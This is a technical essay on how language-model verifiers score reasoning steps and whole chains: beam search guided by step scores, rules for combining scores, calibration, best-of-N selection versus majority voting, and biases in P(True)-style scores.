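Some labels depend on other standards. A program that counts vegetables omits celery from its list, and because no single line contains the omission, the bracket that closes the list gets the (B). A line in a date problem gets a (B) for being redundant, although it makes the date wrong by subtracting a day that it shouldn't. In a commonsense question about a lost appointment book, the opening step, that the answer must be a place where John could have put the book, is true but gets a (B) for failing to consider where John would look when taking a shower.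 A doubtful (B) goes to the statement that the goaltender Robin Lehner is a hockey player, on the grounds that a goaltender is different from a player.

The mixture affects how the search treats errors. Suppose that a sound step scores 0.95, a faulty one scores 0.3, and a five-step chain goes wrong at step 2. If the scores reflect only local validity, the product of the C scores is 0.95⁴ × 0.3 = 0.24. If every later step that inherits the error also scores 0.3, the product is 0.95 × 0.3⁴ = 0.008. An error in the last step would give 0.24 either way. Under the second standard, the chain with the early error scores about one-thirtieth as much as the chain with the late one, although both lead to a wrong answer.

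Xie and colleagues found that C reflected mistakes accumulated from earlier steps, which suggests that the verifier at least partly applied the second standard, despite the many examples of the first. Under either standard, the product of the C scores is hard to interpret as the probability that a chain contains no errors.

### From "faithfulness score" to "correctness score"

The name of C changed between the two versions of the paper, but the formula did not. In the May 2023 version, titled *Decomposition Enhances Reasoning via Self-Evaluation Guided Decoding*, C was the "faithfulness score". In the October version, C is the "correctness score" in the sentence that introduces the formula.

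The October text still uses the old name in places. The appendix describes E as a combination of "generation confidence and faithfulness score", and the main text refers to faithfulness scores when discussing individual chains. Xie's conference slides for *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (2023) use "correctness confidence". The paper's project page uses "evaluation confidence", but the page's citation entry keeps the May title.

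All four names refer to the same number. "Correctness score" describes it best because the verifier receives only the question and the text of the steps, with no information about how the generator arrived at them.

### How much the step scores help

The table gives accuracy in percent with Codex as both generator and verifier. The baseline is the better of the two program-aided methods for arithmetic and ordinary chain of thought for commonsense questions. "Several chains" means a majority vote.

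| Benchmark | Baseline, one chain | With search, one chain | Baseline, several chains | With search, several chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 72.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 85.5 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 54.1 | 55.9 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| SVAMP (varied word problems) | 85.2 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 90.3 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 73.2 | 79.1 | 81.8 | 80.9 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 73.2 | 77.2 | – | – |
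| CommonsenseQA | 77.9 | 78.6 | – | – |
| Sports Understanding | 98.5 | 98.4 | – | – |

The gains are uneven, and they are smaller in percentage points than they may appear from the abstract, which gives relative improvements. The 6.34% improvement on GSM8K is a rise of 5.1 points, from 80.4 to 85.5.

The search uses far more tokens than sampling without it. On GSM8K, a single program-aided chain used about 300 tokens per problem, while the single-chain search used 27,700, including the text the verifier read. With several chains, the figures were 7,400 without the search and 550,000 with it. Sampling many programs and taking a majority vote over their answers reached 80.4% with 7,400 tokens, which is slightly better than the single-chain search with roughly a quarter of the tokens.

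On GSM8K, a single program generated without search gets 72.0% accuracy. Search raises this to 77.1% when guided only by the generator's probability, 74.5% when guided only by the verifier's correctness score C, and 80.2% when guided by both. About five of the eight points gained therefore came from searching with the generator's probability, and adding C contributed about three more. C may be the weaker guide on its own because a line can be correct without making progress, as when a program stores a number it never needs, and such a line can still get a high C. The generator's probability may keep the search closer to how solutions are usually written.

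Xie and colleagues made a fairer comparison of methods using similar computation with Llama-2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. They reduced the number of samples per chain from 16 to 2 and compared the search with majority voting that used a similar number of tokens. On GSM8K, the search reached 46.1% with 12,600 tokens, and voting reached 41.8% with 13,900. The search also scored higher on the other arithmetic tasks, but it did worse than the baseline on commonsense questions. The GSM8K gain is better evidence for step scores than the large Codex gains, because extra computation can't explain it.

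The search helped most on problems that needed many steps, where early errors are likely to do the most damage. It helped very little where the generator was already confident, because the verifier's ranking hardly matters when all the candidates are nearly identical. On an object-counting task, the baseline scored 96.7% and the search scored 96.8%.

A better generator could improve accuracy more than the search. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K with ordinary chain of thought, while Codex scored 85.5% using 550,000 tokens per problem.

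### Where the score went wrong

The results on commonsense questions are weak partly because the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well. On GSM8K, high-scoring chains were clearly more accurate than low-scoring ones, but on StrategyQA, most low-scoring chains also reached the right answer. When the search corrected an answer, C rose more for program-aided chains than for free text. Xie and colleagues conclude that models are generally better at judging reasoning with a clear structure.

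In one of several failures they describe, a StrategyQA question asks whether Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite. The expected answer is yes, because Freya was a goddess of both war and love. One chain argues that the answer is no, because Freya is Norse while the other two are Greek. Its statements about the goddesses' origins are true and its conclusion sounds sensible, and it got high scores despite the wrong answer.

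Some chains that reached the right answer also scored poorly. In a problem about yarn, a program stored the fractions 1/4 and 1/2 under names that suggest amounts of yarn. It multiplied their sum by the length of the skein and got the right answer, 273 yards, but received low scores. Another chain correctly answered that Columbus did not get funding from the rulers of Portugal, but it inferred this from the fact that he was Italian, which lowered its score. That lower score is arguably appropriate, since the inference is poor. Hedged wording such as "it seems" also tended to lower the score. A hedge can be a fair sign that the generator is unsure, but it can equally be a matter of style, so a search that avoids hedges may favour chains that merely sound certain.

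### Later step scorers

Researchers have since kept the search and mostly replaced the prompted verifier with a trained one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a beam search over steps that adds the generator's log-probabilities to a trained model's estimate of how good the partial chain is. The two methods are closely related, since taking the logarithm of E also turns its product into a sum. According to the survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the accuracy of such searches depends heavily on how well the scoring model judges the candidates. The survey also reports that trained step scorers are more sensitive to mathematical logic than to the coherence of ordinary language, much as Codex was.

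*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) instead trains a scorer to estimate the probability that a partial chain will end in the right answer. In beam search on two sets of mathematics problems, this scorer did better than the alternatives in most comparisons. Its target is more clearly defined than "correct" in the prompt with the CDs, and its scores are comparable between chains that take entirely different approaches. But they don't measure whether a step is valid. A true and well-reasoned step that leads to a dead end should get a low score, and a mistake that the generator usually corrects may lower the score only slightly.

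*StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge to write out its reasoning about each part of a chain before giving a verdict, whereas Codex gave its letter first and its reason afterwards. To produce the training labels, the generator continues from different points in the chain, and each part is labeled according to how well those continuations turn out. Reasoning first may allow the judge to work out that Alex weighs 2 pounds less, not 2 pounds more, before it gives a verdict, but it requires generating an explanation for every part of every candidate.

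## Ranking complete rationales

Xie and colleagues' search scores a chain while the generator is still writing it. A simpler approach, called best-of-N selection, is to let the generator finish N separate chains for the same question, score each one, and submit the answer from the highest-scoring chain.

The verifier can score the whole chain with one question, as P(True) does, or score each step, which requires a formula to combine the step scores into a single number.

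### Joining step scores

The product rule multiplies all the step scores, the minimum rule keeps the lowest, the mean rule averages them, and the last-step rule keeps only the score of the final step. These rules can disagree completely. Each of the four invented chains below wins under a different one:

| Chain | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90 | **0.81** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
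| B | six steps at 0.92 | 0.61 | **0.92** | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.98, 0.98, 0.70, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.70 | **0.93** | 0.98 |
| D | 0.60, 0.80, 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.80 | **0.99** |

The product has the clearest meaning. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier steps are right, the product is the probability that the chain contains no error. Chain A ranks first by this rule because it has only two steps that could be wrong. The minimum is high only if a chain has no weak step, but it doesn't show how many weak steps there are. A bad step has little effect on the mean if there are enough good ones around it, so adding trivial steps can raise a chain's mean. The last-step score reflects the earlier steps only if the verifier took them into account.

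The product of the step scores penalises length heavily. Twelve steps at 0.97 give 0.69, while three steps at 0.90 give 0.73, so the shorter chain ranks higher even though each of its steps scores lower. If the scores are accurate, this ranking is correct. But some verifiers may rarely score a step above 0.97, even when it is certainly right. The penalty is then an artefact that favours generators that skip steps or pack several into one line.

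The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for a chain of n steps, removes this penalty and gives the two chains scores of 0.97 and 0.90. However, a single bad step lowers it less in a long chain. If one step scores 0.3 and the rest score 0.95, the geometric mean is 0.65 for three steps and 0.86 for twelve. *Grounding the Score* (2026), which concerns reasoning about images, still found the geometric mean best or nearly best for choosing among eight solutions. Length can also affect the step scores themselves, a bias that *CoLD* (2025) identifies in trained step scorers and tries to remove.

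The best rule depends mainly on what the step scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes scores for whether a step is correct from forecasts of whether the chain will reach the right answer. A forecast already includes the risk from all later steps, so multiplying forecasts counts the same risk several times. If the forecasts for a chain are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the chain now has a 90% chance of reaching the right answer, but the product is only 0.32. The last-step rule did much better than the product or the minimum for scorers trained to forecast, and worse for scorers trained on step labels from humans or from a language model.

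Other results mostly fit this explanation. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the last step's score worked best for a verifier trained to forecast, and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last-step rule did not do very well with scorers trained on human step labels. For scores of step validity, *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) reports that the minimum beat both kinds of mean by a large margin, but *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found the ordinary mean slightly better than the minimum. A prompt such as "is the above step correct?" calls for a judgement, not a forecast, so the product or the minimum is the natural way to combine its scores.

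### How calibration can change a ranking

A shared temperature keeps individual scores in the same order, but it can change the order of chains. Suppose the verifier's logits for (A) exceed those for (B) by 6 and 0.5 on the two steps of chain X, and by 1.5 on both steps of chain Y:

| Temperature | Chain X, steps | Chain X, product | Chain Y, steps | Chain Y, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998, 0.622 | 0.62 | 0.818, 0.818 | **0.67** |
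| 2.5 | 0.917, 0.550 | **0.50** | 0.646, 0.646 | 0.42 |

At both temperatures, X's first step scores highest, Y's two steps tie, and X's second step scores lowest. Yet Y ranks higher at a temperature of 1, and X ranks higher at 2.5, the temperature Kadavath and colleagues needed to correct their overconfident model. At a temperature of 1, X's first step is already so close to the maximum of 1 that its large logit gap adds little to its score, and X's weak second step puts X below Y. At 2.5, the first step's advantage over Y's steps is much larger and outweighs the weak second step.

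When all the gaps are positive, as here, the product ranks chains by their weakest step at a very low temperature. At a very high temperature, it ranks chains of equal length by the sum of their gaps, which is 6.5 for X and 3 for Y. Changing the temperature also reverses the mean's ranking in this example. It can't reverse the ranking under the minimum or the last-step rule, because each returns one of the step scores.

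A developer who multiplies step scores therefore needs the values to be roughly right, even if the only goal is to pick the best chain. Adding the logit gaps instead could avoid this problem, since a temperature divides every sum by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) found that this worked much better than the product or the minimum for a verifier trained on model-generated labels. But the sum grows with length whenever the typical gap is positive, so a long chain of mediocre steps can outscore a short chain of good ones.

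### Verifiers trained to answer "Yes" or "No"

P(True) needs no further training. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce the same kind of score. They showed a model a problem and a solution, followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and trained it to continue with "Yes" or "No". The probability of "Yes" is the solution's score. Also training the model to imitate correct solutions generally made it a better verifier.

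The usual alternative at the time was a reward model with a separate scoring head. This is also a language model, but its developers add a small output layer, or replace the existing one, to produce a single score for a solution instead of a logit for every token. They train it to give correct solutions high scores and incorrect ones low scores. It reads the text once and returns the score without generating any text.

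The two designs performed about equally well, with the "Yes" probability sometimes slightly ahead. The larger gain came from a variant that writes a critique of the solution before it answers. Different critiques of the same solution can reach different verdicts, so Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 of them and averaged:

score = (1/32) × Σ P("Yes" | problem, solution, critique k)

If 24 critiques find an error and end with a "Yes" probability of 0.02, and the other eight miss it and end with 0.98, the score is 0.26.

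In one test problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for buying both. One solution put the total at $8 instead of the correct $16. The scoring head gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the critique-writing verifier gave it 0.0015. On the GSM8K word problems, using a critique-writing verifier to choose among solutions from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4%. On college mathematics questions, choosing the best of 32 solutions gave 56.1% accuracy with critiques and 53.0% with the scoring head.

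The researchers made the training critiques for GSM8K by giving Gemini 1.0 Pro a reference solution and having it assess other solutions, and they kept only critiques whose verdict was right. As with P(True), the verdict was about the answer, not the steps. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) instead has the verifier write out its reasoning about each step.

### Comparison with a majority vote

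The main alternative to all these methods is a majority vote over the final answers (self-consistency). It needs no verifier, and it works well when correct chains agree on an answer and wrong ones give many different answers. Zhang and colleagues' critique-writing verifier beat it when both used the same number of solutions, but that comparison doesn't count the compute used to write the critiques.

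Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) calculated how much computation verification takes in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. The total is proportional to S(1 + λV), where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of critiques per solution, and λ is the length of a critique relative to a solution. Their trained verifier wrote critiques about twice as long as the solutions (λ = 2), so a solution with 32 critiques required 65 times as much computation as a solution alone. With Llama-3.1-8B on the MATH competition problems, the verifier matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions but eight times as much computation. With 128 times the computation, it beat the vote's best result by 3.8%.

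The same pattern appeared with other models. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, needed four times the computation to match the vote on a set of hard competition problems, and 16 times for a 2.5% gain. With Llama-3.3-70B on science questions, the same gain took 256 times the computation. That test used only 64 questions, so the gain amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers. The case for critiques is stronger on hard problems, where Singhi and colleagues saw relative improvements of up to 30% at large budgets.

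A verifier with a scoring head is far cheaper. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained one with 1.5 billion parameters and used it to rank solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Generating 32 solutions to a competition problem took 1,434 seconds, and scoring them took 1.7 seconds. A generative verifier that checked each solution twice took another 3,424 seconds. Accuracy in percent with 32 solutions was as follows:

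| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest-scoring solution | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Vote weighted by score | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

On all three mathematics sets, which include problems from the school competition AIME, picking the highest-scoring solution did worse than a plain vote for the most common answer. Choosing the answer with the highest total score across its solutions beat the plain vote on every set, including GPQA's graduate-level science questions. The verifier read only the final write-up of each solution, because Montgomery and colleagues removed the long reasoning before it. Its scores can therefore improve the choice of answer, but they are not evidence about that reasoning.

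Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested weighted voting with P(True) itself. After each chain, the same model rated its confidence as 0 or 1, and the score was the probability of "1". This added about 20 prompt tokens and one generated token per chain. They tested nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on four sets of reasoning questions. On average, the weighted vote with ten chains was as accurate as an unweighted vote with 18.6 chains.

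P(True) scores for one question tend to lie close together, so the method spreads them out by giving each chain a weight proportional to exp(score/T). Suppose two chains answer 14 with scores of 0.60 and 0.62, and a third answers 16 with 0.97. Adding the raw scores selects 14, by 1.22 to 0.97. At T = 0.2 the weights are about 20, 22 and 128, so 16 wins. The method approaches a plain vote as T grows and best-of-N as T shrinks to zero. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T on a tenth of the questions, so the method needs some labelled data.

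They also compared pairs of one correct and one incorrect chain for the same question. P(True) gave the correct chain the higher score in 62.3% of pairs, where chance is 50%. A written confidence of 0 or 1 reached only 52.2%, even though it was the best calibrated of the four methods tested. This accuracy makes P(True) useful for weighting votes among many chains, but a weak basis for picking a single one.

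Weighting votes by verifier score doesn't always help. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), summing the verifier scores for each answer reached 42.4% on MATH with 64 solutions, compared with 44.6% for the plain vote.

A verifier is most valuable when the right answer is in the minority. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared a verifier with voting on GSM8K questions whose 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. When correct samples were in the majority, voting was right 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. When they were in the minority, voting was right only 19.3% of the time, and the verifier did enough better on these questions to lead slightly overall, 76.5% to 75.4%. Agreement among samples is also a poor guarantee of correctness. In one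 comparison in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the majority answer of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong in 48% of the cases where at least 80% of its samples agreed.

When a verifier beats the vote, it may do so by solving the problem itself and favouring chains that match its own answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examined this possibility with questions about videos. It found some real gains from selection, including 7.94 points over the vote on one benchmark, but weak verifiers tended to rely on an answer's position rather than the video. A good best-of-N result is therefore limited evidence that the verifier judged the reasoning.

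### Confidence signals that ask no question

The generator's own token probabilities are available at almost no extra cost. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, use them to measure how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely. For a chain of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,

self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ)

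where pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary token j at position i. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a position where each has a probability of 0.25 contributes 0, and one with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 contributes 2.08. The measure depends on how concentrated the predictions are, whichever token the model ends up writing.

On MATH, with 64 chains from Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the chain with the highest self-certainty gave 56.7% accuracy, well below the vote's 63.4%. Kang and colleagues then ranked the chains by self-certainty and gave more votes to those near the top, which raised accuracy to 64.1%. The gains over the vote on three other benchmarks were also under one point, and they had to choose how steeply the votes fell with rank.

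In the comparison by Taubenfeld and colleagues, asking the question was worth the small amount of extra computation. Weighting votes by P(True) saved 46% of the chains, compared with 31% for weighting by the length-adjusted probability of the generated text. They didn't test self-certainty, which came out in the same month.

Other methods look for local drops in confidence. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) filters out chains with low-confidence stretches and can stop generating them early, which is impossible when the model is questioned only after the chain is finished. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes the method's score as the lowest average confidence over any window of consecutive tokens. A longer chain has more windows and so more chances of a low average, much as a chain with more steps has more chances of a low minimum.

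Raw confidence can also be high for wrong answers. In *Guided by Gut*, Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues found that one model's confidence in its wrong answers averaged 0.95. Further training that penalized confident mistakes reduced this to 0.88. A search guided by the retrained model's confidence was about as accurate as one guided by a trained step scorer, and up to eight times faster.

### Why a larger N also selects the verifier's mistakes

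Sampling more chains makes it more likely that the generator produces a correct one, but also that it produces a wrong one that the verifier scores highly. Best-of-N submits the highest-scoring chain, so its accuracy at large N depends on how reliable the verifier's highest scores are.

Suppose that 40% of a generator's chains for a question are correct, and that the verifier's scores fall into three groups:

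| Score | Correct chains | Wrong chains | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 1% | 3% | 25% |
| High | 29% | 7% | 81% |
| Low | 10% | 50% | 17% |

This verifier is fairly good overall, with an AUROC of 0.775, but it gives its highest scores to a few wrong chains, perhaps ones that misread the question in a tempting way. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, it picks a correct chain 40% of the time with one chain, 64% with eight, 54% with 16 and 29% with 64. With eight chains, the best score is usually in the "high" group. With 64, it is almost always in the "very high" group, where only a quarter of the chains are correct.

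Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that, in general, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of correct chains in the top score group as N grows. If the system instead accepts every chain above a threshold and submits one of them at random, accuracy rises toward the share correct among all accepted chains. In the example, accepting both upper groups would bring accuracy to 30/40 = 75%. Always choosing the top-scoring chain can therefore be less accurate than choosing at random among those above a threshold.

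Real verifiers sometimes show this decline. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, an ordinary step scorer chose among solutions to GSM-Plus, a set of altered school word problems, and accuracy fell from 43.6% with 8 solutions to 29.5% with 128. With the paper's own scorer, which also reads the steps in reverse order, accuracy fell only from 47.5% to 44.6%. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that with 128 chains, choosing the highest-scoring one was on average more than ten points less accurate than a weighted vote. In a vote, one overrated chain has little influence unless many others share its answer.

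The problem is worse on hard questions, because correct chains are rare and even a small error rate produces many false approvals. Suppose a verifier approves every correct chain and 5% of wrong ones. The share of approved chains that are wrong is about 5% if half of all chains are correct, but 71% if only 2% are. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked approved solutions and found that errors were more common among those that took more attempts to obtain. Judges based on language models underestimated the problem.

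More checks per chain help only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems, and a third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Taking a majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen model, barely changed the accuracy of the selected answers. On GPQA, where the models' mistakes overlapped less, the same procedure with 64 candidates raised accuracy by 4.8 points.

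## What changes the score when the reasoning stays the same

Swapping the two options, rewording the question or padding a step with extra words can change the score a verifier gives a chain, even though the reasoning is no better or worse. A correctness score therefore contains measurement error. A bias that adds the same amount to the logit gap of every step harms calibration but keeps the steps in order. It can still reorder whole chains when a developer multiplies step scores, as a shared temperature can. A bias that favours some steps over others also distorts the order of the steps, and subtracting a constant can't correct it.

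### Letters and positions

A model may favour the letter A, or whichever option comes first, regardless of the options' content. The usual check is to score each step twice, with "correct" as option A the first time and option B the second. If "correct" gets a probability of 0.90 as option A and 0.60 as option B, the average is 0.75 and the gap of 0.30 measures the bias.

Averaging the logits instead gives a slightly different result. The two scores correspond to logit gaps of 2.20 and 0.41 in favour of "correct". If the preference for A adds a fixed amount b to an unbiased gap q, then

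q + b = 2.20 and q − b = 0.41,

so q is 1.30 and b is 0.90. The unbiased score would then be 1 / (1 + e^−1.30) = 0.79. A preference of this size would raise an evenly balanced step from 0.50 to 0.71. The swap changes the letter and the position together, so it cancels both preferences but doesn't show which one was at work.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) measured preferences for particular answer letters in 41 open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On questions with at least three options, a model's accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 percentage points depending on which letter held the right answer. Estimating each model's letter preference from a few questions and dividing it out cut this range to 9.6 points. But reordering the options still changed the answers to almost as many questions as before, perhaps because the preference varies from question to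 question. Combining each order with its reverse cut the range to 8.2 points and made answers change less often. Using both methods cut the range to 5.3 points.

However, stable answers were not always right. Combining the two orders raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points. A step that scores 0.90 in both versions of the prompt passes a test for letter bias but may still be wrong.

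*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in the recent models it covered. The clear exception was OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, which favored the last option by up to 23.3 points in yes/no questions, but favored the first by 15.8 points when it restated its view in an open format. A correction estimated with one prompt may therefore increase the bias with another.

### "Correct", "true" and "yes"

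The words that express the verdict matter as well. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, had four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judge their own answers to mathematics, trivia and exam questions. They kept the answers fixed and changed only how the model had to respond:

| Required response | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Yes" for correct, "No" for incorrect | 0.788 |
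| "True" for correct, "False" for incorrect | 0.779 |
| "Correct" or "Incorrect" | 0.779 |
| A for correct, B for incorrect | 0.744 |
| B for correct, A for incorrect | 0.726 |
| "Yes" or "No" to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.665 |
| "No" for correct, "Yes" for incorrect | 0.617 |
| "False" for correct, "True" for incorrect | 0.593 |

The three ordinary word pairs perform almost equally well. Letters do slightly worse, probably because the model has to translate its judgement into an arbitrary symbol. This is consistent with the earlier finding that letters help in multiple-choice questions, because the alternative there was to write out a whole option, whereas "yes" and "true" are usually single tokens.

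The models apparently had much the same information about which answers were right in every format, including those with the low figures at the bottom, but their output often didn't reflect it when the words had unusual meanings. Jang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations and removed the part of it that responded to the form of the question. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.82 in every format.

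Rewording the prompt can change individual scores while barely changing the average. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for the probability that a given answer was correct, then asked again in equivalent words. The stated probabilities changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), however, two prompts gave a small DeepSeek model similar calibration errors, 0.320 and 0.339, on a set of science questions. Both results can hold if the upward and downward shifts roughly cancel. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, found that changing the language of the instruction shifted the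 calibration error by up to 0.04 on identical answers.

The usual remedy is to average the score over several wordings of the question. If wording shifts a score by about 0.08 at random, averaging four independent wordings halves the typical error to 0.04. But the wordings must have the same meaning. A statement can be true without being a correct step in the argument, so averaging scores for "true" and "correct" mixes two questions.

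Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the wordings share, such as a preference for saying that things are correct. Swapping the options doesn't remove it either, because "correct" is the affirmative verdict in both versions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated this preference from preferences for particular words, letters and positions by varying each independently. With reasoning turned off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna was 42 percentage points more likely to choose a course of action when choosing it meant giving the affirmative verdict. A conventional test, which compares answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", had found almost no bias in the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning strongly preferred the word "no" but had no clear preference for either verdict.

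These were moral dilemmas, which often have no right answer, so the effects on arithmetic may be much smaller. The direction of the effect also varies. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models supported 74.5% of a set of value statements when they gave graded ratings but only 60.7% when they answered yes or no.

Asking whether a step is *incorrect* and subtracting the result from 1 should in principle reveal a bias toward answering yes. But the table shows that models handle the negated question badly, so this remedy may add more error than it removes. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) instead has the model invent and score rival answers, then scales the scores down according to their total. If two incompatible answers score 0.9 and 0.6, dividing by the sum of 1.5 reduces the first to 0.60. This improved the calibration of P(True),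 but it requires rivals that can't all be right, and two differently worded next steps in a solution are often both right.

### Probability on other tokens

A score that compares only two tokens can hide the fact that the model gave most of its probability to other tokens. Suppose a verifier gives A a probability of 0.006 and B a probability of 0.002, and nearly all the rest goes to words such as "Sure" or "The". Renormalising, which means dividing by the total for the two options, gives A a score of 0.006 / 0.008 = 0.75. A verifier that gives A 0.75 and B 0.25 gets the same score, even though A and B account for all of its probability and less than 1% of the first verifier's.

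This is a realistic problem with chat models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) note in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that these models usually open with phrases like "Certainly", and that their first-token probabilities match their accuracy poorly.

Using the raw probability of A instead avoids hiding the problem but brings it into the ranking:

| | A | B | Other tokens | Raw score | Renormalised score |
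|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Step 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Step 2 gets a higher raw score only because the verifier was less likely to start its reply to step 1 with a letter. Renormalising is usually better here, provided the developer also records the total probability of A and B and treats scores as unreliable when that total is small. Ending the prompt with an open bracket, as in the baker example, raises the total.

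Spelling variants cause a smaller version of the same problem, since "True", "true" and "True" with a leading space can all be separate tokens. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* adds the variants' probabilities, while Yeom and colleagues take the highest logit on each side. If two variants of "True" have logits of 2.0 and 1.9 and the only likely variant of "False" has 1.0, P(True) is 0.84 with the first method and 0.73 with the second. Two papers may therefore report different values of P(True) for the same output.

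### The examples in the prompt

The labels of the worked examples can also bias the score. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Zhao and others that models favour the most common label among the examples, the label of the most recent examples, and words that are common in general. A prompt with eight steps marked A and two marked B, ending in an A, would raise the score through at least two of these biases.

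The obvious response is to balance the labels and shuffle the examples, but with equal numbers of A and B, the model may score steps as if half of them were correct. If the real figure is 95%, the scores may be too low. Examples drawn at random from the generator's own output should match the real rate better, but a small sample may contain no incorrect steps.

Zhao and colleagues corrected for the bias by measuring it on an input with no content. The developer replaces the step with a blank or "N/A", records the logit gap and subtracts that gap from the gap for every real step. If the blank scores 0.80 (a gap of 1.39) and a real step scores 0.90 (a gap of 2.20), the corrected gap is 0.81 and the corrected score is 0.69.

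The method assumes that an unbiased verifier would give the blank 0.50. This is doubtful for a question about correctness, because a blank isn't a correct step and a good verifier might reasonably reject it. Ok and colleagues note that estimates from content-free inputs can do harm in classification tasks. The method also can't improve the ranking of single steps, because its correction is constant.

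Another option is to estimate the model's preference for the letter A from its average score over many real steps. That average also depends on how many of the steps are correct, so the developer has to score the same steps with the letters swapped to distinguish a preference for A from a high share of correct steps.

### The verifier's own text

Kadavath and colleagues observed that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible. Part of this effect comes from where the text appears in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models the same answers to exam questions twice, once as the model's own reply and once in the user's message. P(True) was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, with differences ranging from 7 points for Qwen3-30B to 31 for the smallest Gemma model.

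The models gave higher scores to answers placed in the assistant's turn. These answers were the exam's ready-made options, so the effect didn't come from the models recognising their own style. A simple remedy is to present the reasoning as material from the user, without mentioning its author. This reduced the average calibration error by about 0.10, but the benefit varied between models. For Qwen3-4B, the scores fell by 16 points and the calibration error hardly changed.

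It is harder to establish whether models also prefer their own writing because it is their own. Many studies have a judge compare its own answer with another model's and count how often it wrongly prefers its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that the judge got these questions wrong, so it may be unable to tell which answer is better. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The judges preferred the substitute nearly as often, and only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control.

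On competition mathematics, almost no preference remained on average. On the MMLU exam questions, some large models still had a clear preference, including one of 23 points for Llama-3.3-70B. The models were choosing between two answers, so these figures don't translate directly into shifts in a correctness score. They do suggest that a verifier has trouble with its own mistakes mainly because it lacks the knowledge to recognize them, which hiding the author can't fix.

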